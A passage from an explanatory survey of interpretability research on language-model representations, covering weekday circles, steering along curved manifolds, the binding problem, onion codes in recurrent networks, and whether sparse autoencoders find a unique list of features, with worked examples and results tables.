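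The addition relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. They fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

These results are compatible with those of Engels' team, who edited the model's representation of the day before the model used it in a sum. The calendar circle stores one of the inputs, and the model does the addition on circles unrelated to the seven-day week. Feucht's team studied only one model, so other models may calculate differently.

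### Is a plane still linear?

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Two dot products are enough to read a position on the circle, and adding a vector is enough to change it. Engels' team agree that the circles are linear in that each lies in a small linear subspace, and call them non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

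Chris Olah of Anthropic responded to their work in a 2024 note by dropping the requirement of a single direction. What matters on his account is that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. The central equation then becomes

a(x) = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is now a short list of numbers and Vᵢ is a matrix that places the list in activation space. For the weekday circle, the list would contain the two coordinates in the table. This version still allows superposition, provided that the planes and other small subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another.

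The new equation needs a rule for when several numbers belong to one feature, because otherwise we could bundle any two features together and call them a plane. Engels et al. propose that a feature is reducible if some choice of axes splits it into statistically independent parts, as might be possible for latitude and longitude, or if it is a mixture of features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Formally, a feature is a mixture if some of its points lie in a smaller space, such as a line within the plane, and the others lie outside it.

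The coordinates of the weekday circle are clearly not independent. If the first is −0.90, the second must be 0.43 or −0.43, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. It is less clear whether the circle is a mixture. If it consists of seven isolated points, a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the cases, so the circle is reducible under the strict definition. In practice, the team measured how reducible each group of latents was. When 1,000 groups from GPT-2 were ranked from least to most reducible, those for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

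We can also treat each day as a feature with its own direction, pointing from the centre of the circle to that day's position. Projecting Tuesday's position onto the seven directions gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.7 picks out the right day. This is superposition with seven features in two dimensions. It works as long as only one day is active at a time.

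The number circles are harder to break up in this way. With a period of 2, the circle has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, so a single direction is enough. For longer periods, each neuron adds its own vector in the plane, and the angle of the sum gives the answer. Both coordinates are needed to determine that angle. If Kantamneni's and Feucht's teams are right about the mechanism, these circles refute the claim that every feature a network computes with is a single number, but not Olah's version of the hypothesis, which allows for planes.

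### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Whether the days of the week are one circular feature or seven separate ones depends partly on whether the arcs between the days represent anything, and Engels' team thought they might. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation vector towards Sunday's position, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday's.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested a more general form of this idea in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or people's ages. For each answer, they averaged the layer 28 activation vectors of the questions that shared it. They then drew a smooth curve, which is a simple kind of manifold, through the averages for each kind of answer. Finally, they moved the activation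 vector from one answer to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

On the idealised circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, and no day is near it. In the experiment, steps along the curve shifted the model's answer smoothly through the values in between. Steps along the straight line made the answer jump between values that aren't neighbours, and around the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any of the days. Wurgaft's team also drew a curve through the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the outputs along each path strayed from it, so a lower score means more natural output.

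| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curves for letters and ages don't close into loops, so curved representations aren't limited to cyclic concepts. A search starting from the outputs, for activation vectors that would produce a natural sequence of them, also found paths that bent in roughly the same way as the curves.

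Both routes end at the same point, so adding the full difference between Monday and Thursday still turns Monday into Thursday. The results count against the assumption that adding half the difference produces something halfway between. Ordinary steering relies on that assumption whenever it scales a vector to get more or less of a behaviour.

Curved representations might also explain why steering vectors work well for some behaviours and badly for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly. This evidence is indirect, because the differences would also point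 in different directions if a dataset mixed several linear features or labelled its examples poorly.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, have since challenged the idea that the weekday circle is continuous. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where activation vectors translate almost directly into output probabilities. When they moved around the circle at layer 2 instead, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They also measured how much a small change at each point of the plane affects layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days and along spokes running inwards and outwards from them. The model's scores for the names of the days account for much of this pattern. Naturally occurring activation vectors often lie in such insensitive regions, but why they do is poorly understood.

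More direct evidence comes from their search for anything that might occupy the arcs:

- Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the day by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. Shifting the day halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's prediction of the hour by about a minute at most. An equally large shift along a direction outside the plane changed it by between one and two hours.
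- Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation vector towards the centre along one day's spoke. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.
- In 16-token excerpts from web pages, the preceding text shifted all seven days by roughly the same vector. Once the team subtracted this shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

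Much of this fits a linear account surprisingly well. Time of day seems to have its own direction, context acts by addition, and distance from the centre grows with confidence, as Olah's condition on scaling would suggest. The days themselves behave as alternatives that the model doesn't mix. When a sentence left open whether the day was Monday or Wednesday, the activation vectors stayed near those two days' spokes. Averaging the two positions would have given a point on Tuesday's spoke.

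The weekday circle is a weaker counterexample than it seemed in 2024, since seven overlapping directions describe most of what Gupta's team found. There are only seven weekdays, but curves for continuous quantities such as colour may be different, and the team suggest testing those next. They note that researchers including Tiblias and colleagues have recovered from activation vectors the relationships between real places and times, which also vary continuously.

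### Red squares and blue circles

Adding features together can also lose information, even when each feature is a single direction. If an activation vector represents a picture of a red square and a blue circle as the sum red + square + blue + circle, a picture of a blue square and a red circle has the same sum, so the sum doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. Researchers call this the binding problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck on top of a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara on top of a duck.

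A network could avoid the problem by having a separate feature for every combination, such as "red square". Ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 features instead of 20, and a dictionary of such features wouldn't show what red squares have in common with red circles. Wattenberg and Viégas review several other mechanisms. One of them multiplies the description of each object by a different matrix before adding:

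r = Ax + By

Let x be the colour of the square and y the colour of the circle, with red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1). Let the matrix A put its input into the first two of four coordinates, and let B put its input into the last two. Then Ax + By is (1, 0, 0, 1) for a red square and a blue circle, and (0, 1, 1, 0) for a blue square and a red circle. The plain sum x + y is (1, 1) for both. A and B don't need separate coordinates, because two random rotations of a high-dimensional space also send red to nearly perpendicular directions. Attention heads do something similar, since each head multiplies what it copies from another token by its own matrix.

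This solution is still linear. A dot product with A × red detects a red square, and an edit can add or remove that vector. But the network now has two directions for red, and a sparse autoencoder would probably list them as two unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call them echo features and suggest that they could mislead attempts at steering. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to the current token's. A probe for toxic language might learn the copy's direction because it predicts toxicity well, while the network's next word depends more on the original. Several researchers have found that the best vector for predicting a behaviour isn't the best one for steering it. Echo features could explain this, but so could a probe that picks up an irrelevant correlation, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe their explanation as speculative.

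Transformers keep a separate vector for every token, which gives them another way to represent which words belong together. In a mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt described in 2023, the vectors for "red" and "square" could both carry one arbitrary tag, and the vectors for "blue" and "circle" another. A later layer could then pair the words by matching their tags. Like the loop counter in Smith's example, such a tag could be a direction without corresponding to anything in the text.

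Because of the binding problem, we can't determine what an activation vector represents from a list of the active concepts alone. We also need to know how the network attaches the concepts to one another, though every feature could still be a direction.

### When length records position

Remembering a sequence is also a binding problem, because the network has to record which token came in which position. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Gated recurrent units are an older type of network that reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single activation vector. The researchers expected each position to have its own linear subspace, much like the slots created by the matrices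 A and B.

The larger networks worked like this, but the smallest ones wrote all the tokens into the same subspace at different scales. This is roughly like storing 3, 7 and 2 in order by adding 3, 0.7 and 0.02 to get 3.72. To read the 7, we first have to remove the 3. Csordás' team call this an onion representation because we have to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

They tested each possible code by using it to replace symbols in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The table shows how often this worked when they treated positions as separate subspaces, pairs of neighbouring symbols as separate subspaces, or positions as layers of an onion.

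| Numbers in the activation vector | Positions as subspaces | Pairs as subspaces | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

All these networks learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly. The onion edits also worked in the large networks, so evidence that a network uses one code doesn't rule out the other.

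A lack of dimensions may explain the difference. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 possible features of the form "symbol s is in position p", with at most nine active at once. For these numbers, the formulas of Garg and colleagues, again without constants, give a requirement of about 31 dimensions for unrestricted decoding and between 125 and 450 for reading by dot products. The networks changed from the onion to separate subspaces over roughly that second range. The match may be a coincidence, since the missing constants could be large and the formulas ignore the fact that each position holds only one symbol.

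The onion is a stronger counterexample than the circles. Its positions all share one linear subspace, and any direction in that subspace picks up several of them at once, so finding the subspace doesn't isolate a position. The onion also meets only half of Olah's definition. The tokens do combine by addition, and Csordás' team edited them by adding the scaled difference between two symbols' vectors. But shortening a symbol's vector moves the symbol to a different position, whereas under the definition it should only make the symbol less intense.

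This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis as a law about all neural networks. It provides little evidence about large language models, which have much more capacity and a different architecture. Lee and colleagues list the onion only for recurrent networks, and most of their counterexamples from language models are circles or spirals.

Othello-GPT's board state became linearly readable once "mine" and "yours" replaced "black" and "white", but no relabelling of symbols and positions will make the onion readable by a dot product. The activation vector itself would first have to be transformed, for instance by a procedure that splits 3.72 into its digits. Some such transformation exists for any code whose contents can be recovered, so if we allow it, every representation counts as linear.

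## Is there one right list of features?

Even when an activation vector is a sum of directions, there may be more than one way to write the sum. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a single right list of features would have to be unique (every sound method arrives at the same list), complete (it leaves out nothing the network represents) and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They argue that sparse autoencoders don't produce such a list. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues published a theory in which the list does exist and larger autoencoders recover more of it.

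### Six latents or nine

Smith's example of coloured shapes shows how two lists can both fit. Suppose the three colours and three shapes have perpendicular directions, and every input combines one colour with one shape, each at strength 1. A dictionary could then have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
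| Latents active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

With three colours and three shapes, the sparsity penalty favours nine features, one for each combination, over six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. But only the six would still work on red triangles if the training data had contained none.

This process can continue past nine. For any finite collection of activation vectors, a dictionary could have one latent per vector, pointing in that vector's direction. Each input would then activate a single latent and be reconstructed exactly. The total activation would also be as low as possible, because reaching the same point by adding vectors in other directions can't take less total length. No other dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly would have a lower training loss, but this one would explain nothing. Real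 autoencoders avoid this outcome because they have far fewer latents than training examples.

### Splitting and absorption

Real autoencoders also replace general latents with specific ones as they get larger. Bricken's team found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into three latents in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied such changes using the first letters of words, since the correct answer is always known. They showed the language model Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at the new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then looked for latents that detected the same letters in published autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

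One autoencoder had two latents for the letter L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. This is called feature splitting. It does little harm because anyone who finds both latents can combine them.

Another autoencoder had a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for "short" fired instead, and it had absorbed the S feature. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the sum. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect when Chanin's team first removed the S component from its direction.

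The sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The vector for "short" is s + w, and the vector for another S word is just s. Now let the latent for "short" contribute w + δs, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, and let the S latent fire at strength 1 − δ on "short". The sum is still right:

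(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the S feature. The average total activation of the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Raising δ always lowers this total and never affects the reconstruction, so training favours full absorption, with δ = 1. Chanin's team confirmed this in a small simulation in which the general feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one on 5 per cent. Here p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, so absorption lowers the average total from 0.30 to 0.25. The formula allows w + δs to be longer than 1. If every direction must have length 1, the latent for "short" fires at 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

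The same reasoning applies to splitting. If the latent for lower-case l also contains the general L direction, a separate L latent is redundant on those words. The general latent disappears if specific latents replace it in every case, but if they replace it in only some, it remains and doesn't fire on those.

These gaps are easy to miss because researchers usually judge a latent by the inputs on which it fires. A latent that appeared to detect deception could have similar gaps. Chanin's team found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in the wider and sparser ones. Autoencoders that allowed more latents to be active had less absorption, but their letter latents also fired on many words with the wrong first letter. The team concluded that adjusting size and sparsity alone would not solve the problem.

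### Moving latents and taking them apart

Leask's team tested completeness by moving latents from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small. They then added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. A fall in error meant that the latent added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that it duplicated information already there. A latent usually reduced the error if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

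By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest, which had 768. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. The larger dictionary's squared error was 18 per cent below the smaller one's. Adding all 657 new latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent, so new information seems to account for about half of the improvement. The rest would come from describing the same information more finely. The error was still falling at 98,304 latents, so none of the smaller dictionaries was complete.

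To test whether latents are atomic, the team trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It learned to reconstruct each direction from a few of 2,304 new directions, called meta-latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words starting with a capital E.

These decompositions used about four meta-latents per direction and explained 55 per cent of the variance of the 49,152 directions. A rough calculation suggests that the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5 per cent. The latents clearly share parts, and many of the meta-latents closely resembled ordinary latents from a small GPT-2 dictionary.

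The decompositions also made sense as descriptions, to some extent. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the latent out of five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so it rarely had to distinguish Einstein from, say, Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist. A model that tells the two men apart must represent some further difference between them, which may lie in the 45 per cent of the variance that the meta-latents left unexplained. If so, the Einstein latent is not atomic, but the shared parts alone could not replace it, because its direction also includes a part of its own.

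### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose reported this in 2025 in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. How much the dictionaries differ depends on their size. Peng's team trained pairs of autoencoders on the same vectors from Google's model gemini-embedding-2, changing only the seed, and matched directions with a cosine of at least 0.7. With 512 latents, 92 per cent of the directions had a match. This fell to 87 per cent with 4,096 latents and 54 per cent with 32,768.

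Leask's team found better agreement in GPT-2, where 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. Their matching rule was looser because it let several latents in one dictionary share a counterpart in the other, whereas Peng's team allowed each direction only one partner. The models and training methods also differed, so the two results don't conflict. Still, nearly half of the latents in the 32,768-latent Gemini dictionary depended on the seed, which is evidence against finding one right list by training a single large autoencoder.

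### The theory of atomic features

Peng's team begin by postulating that the central equation holds exactly for every input, with M features in total, at most K of them active at once, and no negative strengths. The directions must also satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where the columns of the matrix A are the directions and γ is a fixed positive number. This ensures that the vector determines the features. If two lists of at most K active features gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries and A would turn it into zero, which the condition forbids.

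Under an extra assumption called richness, the team prove that every exact dictionary needs at least K active features on some inputs, and that any exact dictionary with the same M and K is this one in a different order. A smaller dictionary must use at least 2K features on some inputs. For example, if a dictionary has a million features and at most ten are active, an exact dictionary with even one fewer feature would need at least 20 for some input. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that use K or more features, but these reduce neither the size of the dictionary nor the number of active features.

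To prove the last part, the team connect each atomic direction to the directions that a rival dictionary needs to reproduce it. They show that if the rival always uses fewer than 2K features, any group of atomic directions is connected to at least as many rival directions as the group has members. Hall's marriage theorem then implies that each atomic direction can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary can't be smaller.

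Richness is the hardest condition to meet. Any K features must be able to occur together, and their strengths must vary freely. For two features, if we plot one strength against the other, the points must not all fall on a finite number of lines through the origin. The coloured shapes fail in two ways, because red and green never occur together, and whenever red and circle do, their strengths are (1, 1), which is a single point.

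If we treat the nine coloured shapes as the features, with one active at a time, then K is 1 and richness requires only that each feature occurs. The theorem then applies, and the nine coloured shapes are the atoms. The alternative list of six colours and shapes is shorter but uses twice as many active features. "Atomic" in this theory therefore doesn't mean conceptually simple. The nine would no longer be atoms if the strengths varied, because a pale red circle with strengths (0.3, 1) doesn't lie along the same direction as one with strengths (1, 1).

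Richness also excludes the dictionary with one latent per activation vector. When K is at least 2, richness can hold only if there are infinitely many inputs, because a finite number of points always fits on a finite number of lines. A model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so richness can only be an idealisation for it.

### How a small dictionary could find atoms

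Real autoencoders have far too few latents to list every feature, and they only approximate the vectors they are trained on. Peng's team therefore prove another theorem, which they call the recovery principle. It applies to a dictionary with m latents that may use up to K of them at once, provided that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary recovers feature i if

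pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more of the list, starting with the most common features. The principle needs every feature to occur sometimes without each of the others, since no method could separate two features that always appear together.

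The team illustrate the idea with someone who has to describe the view from a window using a small vocabulary. If the view is usually a tree beside a sidewalk, the single word "sidewalktree" describes it. But a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", and the vocabulary would be no smaller than one containing "tree" and "sidewalk". The argument depends on the limited vocabulary, because a larger one could include "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree".

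The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features sure to be recovered grows only with the square root of the number of latents. Ignoring constants, that is 64 features for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072. In simulations, the team's autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the features.

### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that small dictionaries will share features with all larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features common in both. Peng's team tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector so that software can search for texts with similar meanings. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model. These autoencoders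 keep only the k most active latents on each input and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. The team raised k from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

The table shows the share of directions that have a match, again with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. In the columns marked k = 128, the smaller dictionary had the same k as the two largest.

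| Latents | Gemini | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 43% | 51% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 59% | 69% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

About 70 per cent for 4,096 latents is impressive, since each of those directions needed a match in five larger dictionaries. The figure falls to 60 per cent for Gemini and 66 per cent for Nemotron if a match means firing on the same texts instead of pointing the same way. The result for 32,768 latents is less encouraging because those directions needed only two matches. But Gemini dictionaries of that size agreed on just 54 per cent of their directions when only the seed changed, so most of the instability at that size may have little to do with differences in dictionary size.

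To test the prediction about different texts, the team trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections. One contained all the data. The other four were halves of most of that data, split once at random and once by whether a dataset drew on Wikipedia. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched across pairs of collections. For comparison, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 per cent of these directions matched, and typically about 1 per cent did. This comparison is easy to beat, because principal components are known to depend heavily on the data. Still, the halves with and without Wikipedia data had no datasets in common, so shared training examples can't explain the matches between them.

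More common directions were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle requires. In dictionaries with 16,384 or more latents, a randomly chosen direction that persisted was, 80 to 92 per cent of the time, more common than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Rare features are therefore the least stable, which is a problem for anyone checking a model for dangerous behaviour, because such behaviour may be rare in ordinary text.

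### General features that vanish and return

Peng's team also extended their theory to hierarchies, in which a general feature is active whenever one of its specific features is. In their example, the general feature is pet and the specific features are dog and cat. The best dictionary with one latent uses the pet direction plus a little of the other two, and that latent fires on every pet. The best dictionary with two latents uses "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so no latent fires on every pet. A dictionary with three latents can represent pet, dog and cat separately. The general feature should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and later return. On this account, the splitting that others observed is an intermediate stage.

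Like Chanin's team, the team studied features for the first letters of words, and they found this pattern there. For each dictionary, they took the latent that best detected words beginning with "a" and measured how many words with particular opening letters it detected.

| Latents | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

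In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the general "a" direction. In the largest, the general latent again activated on nearly all of these words, and the specific latents existed alongside it. Results were similar for two other hierarchies, places and species, where average recovery at every level, from continent to country and from kingdom to genus, was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

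But these were also the only dictionaries with k = 128. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries the same k, the general letter features no longer vanished. A tight limit on active latents therefore seems to cause much of the splitting, and the general feature's return can't be attributed to dictionary size alone. This fits the recovery principle, which assumes that k equals the true K, but nobody knows the true K of a real model.

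Hierarchies also weaken the claim of uniqueness. If a specific feature with direction d never occurs without a general one with direction g, we can replace d with d − λg, for any positive λ, and raise the general feature's strength to compensate. The sum doesn't change, and each feature is active on the same inputs as before. So for hierarchical features, the theory determines when a feature is active but not its direction.

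Absorption is the same construction with a negative λ. It lowers the strength of the general feature, which can't go below zero. If a word has the general feature at strength 0.5 and the specific one at strength 1, full absorption would need a general latent at −0.5. Peng's team assume that such cases occur, which rules out exact absorption. But Chanin's simulations suggest that this protection is limited. When the general feature's strength varied a little, the general latent fired weakly on the shared inputs as a correction, but the specific latent still absorbed most of the feature.

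### Weighing the two sides

Some of the evidence against a single list is compatible with the atomic theory. If small dictionaries contain only the most common features, larger ones should contain new features, as the stitching experiment found. That experiment shows that particular dictionaries are incomplete, but it doesn't rule out a complete one. Leask's team is itself uncertain whether such a list exists.

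The real conflict is over the composite latents in large dictionaries. Peng's team would attribute them to tight sparsity, and Leask's GPT-2 dictionaries fit that explanation. The largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but the average number active on an input stayed between 35 and 44. In the Gemini dictionaries, the median cosine between latents for different opening letters fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, where k was also twice as large, as we would expect if their shared part had moved into latents of its own. Training a meta-autoencoder on the largest Gemini dictionary would test the explanation directly. If it is right, that dictionary's directions should be much harder to break down than GPT-2's.

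However, the theory is hard to refute without an independent way to find the right k, because its defenders could blame any composite latent on a bad choice of k. In 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed finding it by adjusting k until the learned directions are as close to perpendicular as possible. This helps only if the network's own features are nearly perpendicular, but networks may give related features overlapping directions.

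A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for calling two features the same. Suppose one latent's direction has twice as much "pet" as "dog", and another's has twice as much "pet" as "cat". Their cosine is 0.8, so they would count as a match. To guard against this, Peng's team repeated the comparison across training texts, counting only pairs in which neither direction had any other possible partner. The range barely changed, from 26–59 per cent to 25–57 per cent, so mistaken matches between related latents probably don't explain the agreement.

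It is less clear whether the results carry over to other kinds of model. Leask's and Chanin's teams studied vectors for single tokens in the middle of language models, which later layers process further. An embedding model's final vector summarises a whole text, and the model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so stable features for topics may be easier to find in these vectors. Peng's team suggest testing the activation vectors inside language models next.

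The uniqueness theorem also assumes that the sparse sum is exact for every input, but real dictionaries leave a reconstruction error. If we allow some error, many slightly different dictionaries may fit equally well. The recovery principle allows the learned dictionary to be approximate, but it still assumes that an exact code lies behind the data. Success in the tests doesn't prove that such a code exists, because common topics in the data could produce stable latents without one. Even a unique dictionary might not be the one the network computes with.

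If atomic features reflect the structure of information in general, different models should also share them. A 2026 conference presentation, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, adds this prediction to the theory. Peng's team compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries and found about 11,000 pairs of latents whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7, which is 8 per cent of each dictionary. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the share to about 21 per cent. Shared latents included ones for trade tariffs and for comments in computer code.

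The experiments give better evidence for a shared core of common features than for one complete list. Within a model, much of that core stays the same when the size, seed and training text change. The rarer features depend much more on how the researcher trained the autoencoder.

### Building the hierarchy in

One way to address absorption is to change how autoencoders are trained. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, contain nested dictionaries. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. When the innermost group reconstructs the vector, a specific latent outside the group can't make up for a general latent inside it that fails to activate.

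The earlier example shows why this helps. Suppose the latent for "begins with S" is in the inner dictionary and the latent for "short" is outside it. If the S latent fires at 1 − δ on "short", the inner dictionary fails to reconstruct all of w and a part δ of s, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption now adds δ² to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by λδ, where λ is the penalty's weight. The net change, δ² − λδ, is lowest at δ = λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the best amount of absorption is 0.05, compared with 1 in an ordinary autoencoder.

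The drawback of this protection is that the inner latents have to work without the specific ones, so they tend to pick up a little of what the specific ones represent. The single latent for pets, for example, also contains some dog and cat. The researcher's choice of sizes for the nested groups also affects which features count as general. Nested training therefore reduces gaps in the general latents, but it doesn't show that there is one right list.

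Tree SAE, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2026, is another attempt to learn a hierarchy as part of the dictionary. A strict tree does not suit every set of features, since "red circle" belongs under both "red" and "circle". Peng's team think that large ordinary autoencoders with the right sparsity may make such designs less necessary. In the Gemini dictionary with 131,072 latents, they looked for pairs in which one latent was usually active whenever a rarer one was, and allowed a latent to have several parents. They found 114,762 such pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns, although the autoencoder was not trained to learn a hierarchy.

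## How much of a network's activity do the features leave out?

The three common measures of a real dictionary's reconstruction error can give very different impressions of the same autoencoder.

### Three measures

The share of variance explained compares the error with how much the activation vectors vary in the first place:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

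Here â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of a, and ā is the average of all activation vectors. The score is 0 if the autoencoder always returns the average and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. All three explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

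This doesn't tell us whether the missing part matters to the network. To find out, researchers run the network with â in place of a and measure how much its loss (the cross-entropy on the next token) rises. They often place the result on a scale between the intact network and one with the whole layer set to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_intact)

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. It recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, measured against setting the layer to zero. They put little weight on this figure, because zeroing a layer damages the network so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred a comparison based on training compute. With the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the layer's activity, GPT-4 had the same loss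 as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute.

Both figures can describe the same result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 12.0, and substituting the autoencoder's output raises it only to 2.2. The loss recovered is 9.8 out of 10, or 98 per cent. But the last few tenths of improvement take the most compute in training. If a similar model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.2, inserting the autoencoder raises the loss as much as cutting the training compute by 90 per cent.

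Variance explained can mislead even more. Suppose a layer has two numbers, u and v, where u is 10 or −10, v is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The total variance is 100 + 1 = 101. Suppose also that v alone determines whether the next word is "king" or "queen", and that the model's log-odds for "king" are 3v. The intact model gives the right word a probability of 95 per cent, for a loss of 0.05. A dictionary that reproduces u perfectly but always returns 0 for v explains 99 per cent of the variance. With that dictionary's output in place of the layer, the model gives each word a probability of 50 per cent, and its loss rises to 0.69. Setting the whole layer to zero gives the same loss, so the dictionary has recovered none of the loss.

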